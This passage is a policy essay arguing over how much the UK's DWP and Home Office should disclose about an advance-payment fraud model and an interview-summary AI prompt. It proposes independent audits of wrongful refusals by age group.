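DWP's main argument for secrecy is that fraudsters could use the withheld information, and this danger is real. In the first 18 months after advances went online, DWP suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims worth between £98 million and £147 million. If the model gave weight to how long a claimant had held a bank account, for example, publishing that fact would encourage fraudsters to use older accounts.

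But this argument is much stronger for the model's inputs than for its results. DWP has already published ratios showing that the model refers some age groups more often than others. If it also published the number of genuine requests the model stops in each group, fraudsters would learn very little more, and outsiders could judge how much harm the model does.

The model's direct savings are small, but disclosing its inputs could cost more than it saves if fraudsters returned in large numbers and DWP's other controls missed them. DWP could reduce that risk by publishing a version's details only after replacing that version and checking that the new one works differently.

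The Home Office has a weaker case for secrecy about ACS. It refused to publish the prompt because of concerns about cyber security and abuse of the system. A claimant who knew the prompt might try to phrase her answers so that the summary emphasised them, but the caseworker would still have the transcript. Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026) says that officials also routinely cite national security when they withhold or redact information about immigration AI. National security may justify secrecy about some border surveillance, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding a summary from the claimant whose interview it describes.

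An independent auditor could examine what a department can't safely publish. The auditor would need access to the full model or prompt and the logs, and the freedom to choose which cases to review. The department could check the draft report for details that might help fraudsters, but it should not be able to change the findings. If the department and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, the information regulator could decide.

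For the Advances model, the auditor might recheck 200 refusals of people aged 55 to 65 and 200 of people aged 35 to 44, contacting claimants for missing documents where necessary. If 30 refusals in the older group and 12 in the younger group were wrong, the auditor could publish those numbers, its method and a list of anything DWP had refused to provide, without revealing the model's inputs. DWP would then have to explain why 15% of the refusals checked in the older group and 6% in the younger group were wrong, and would know which 42 people to contact first.
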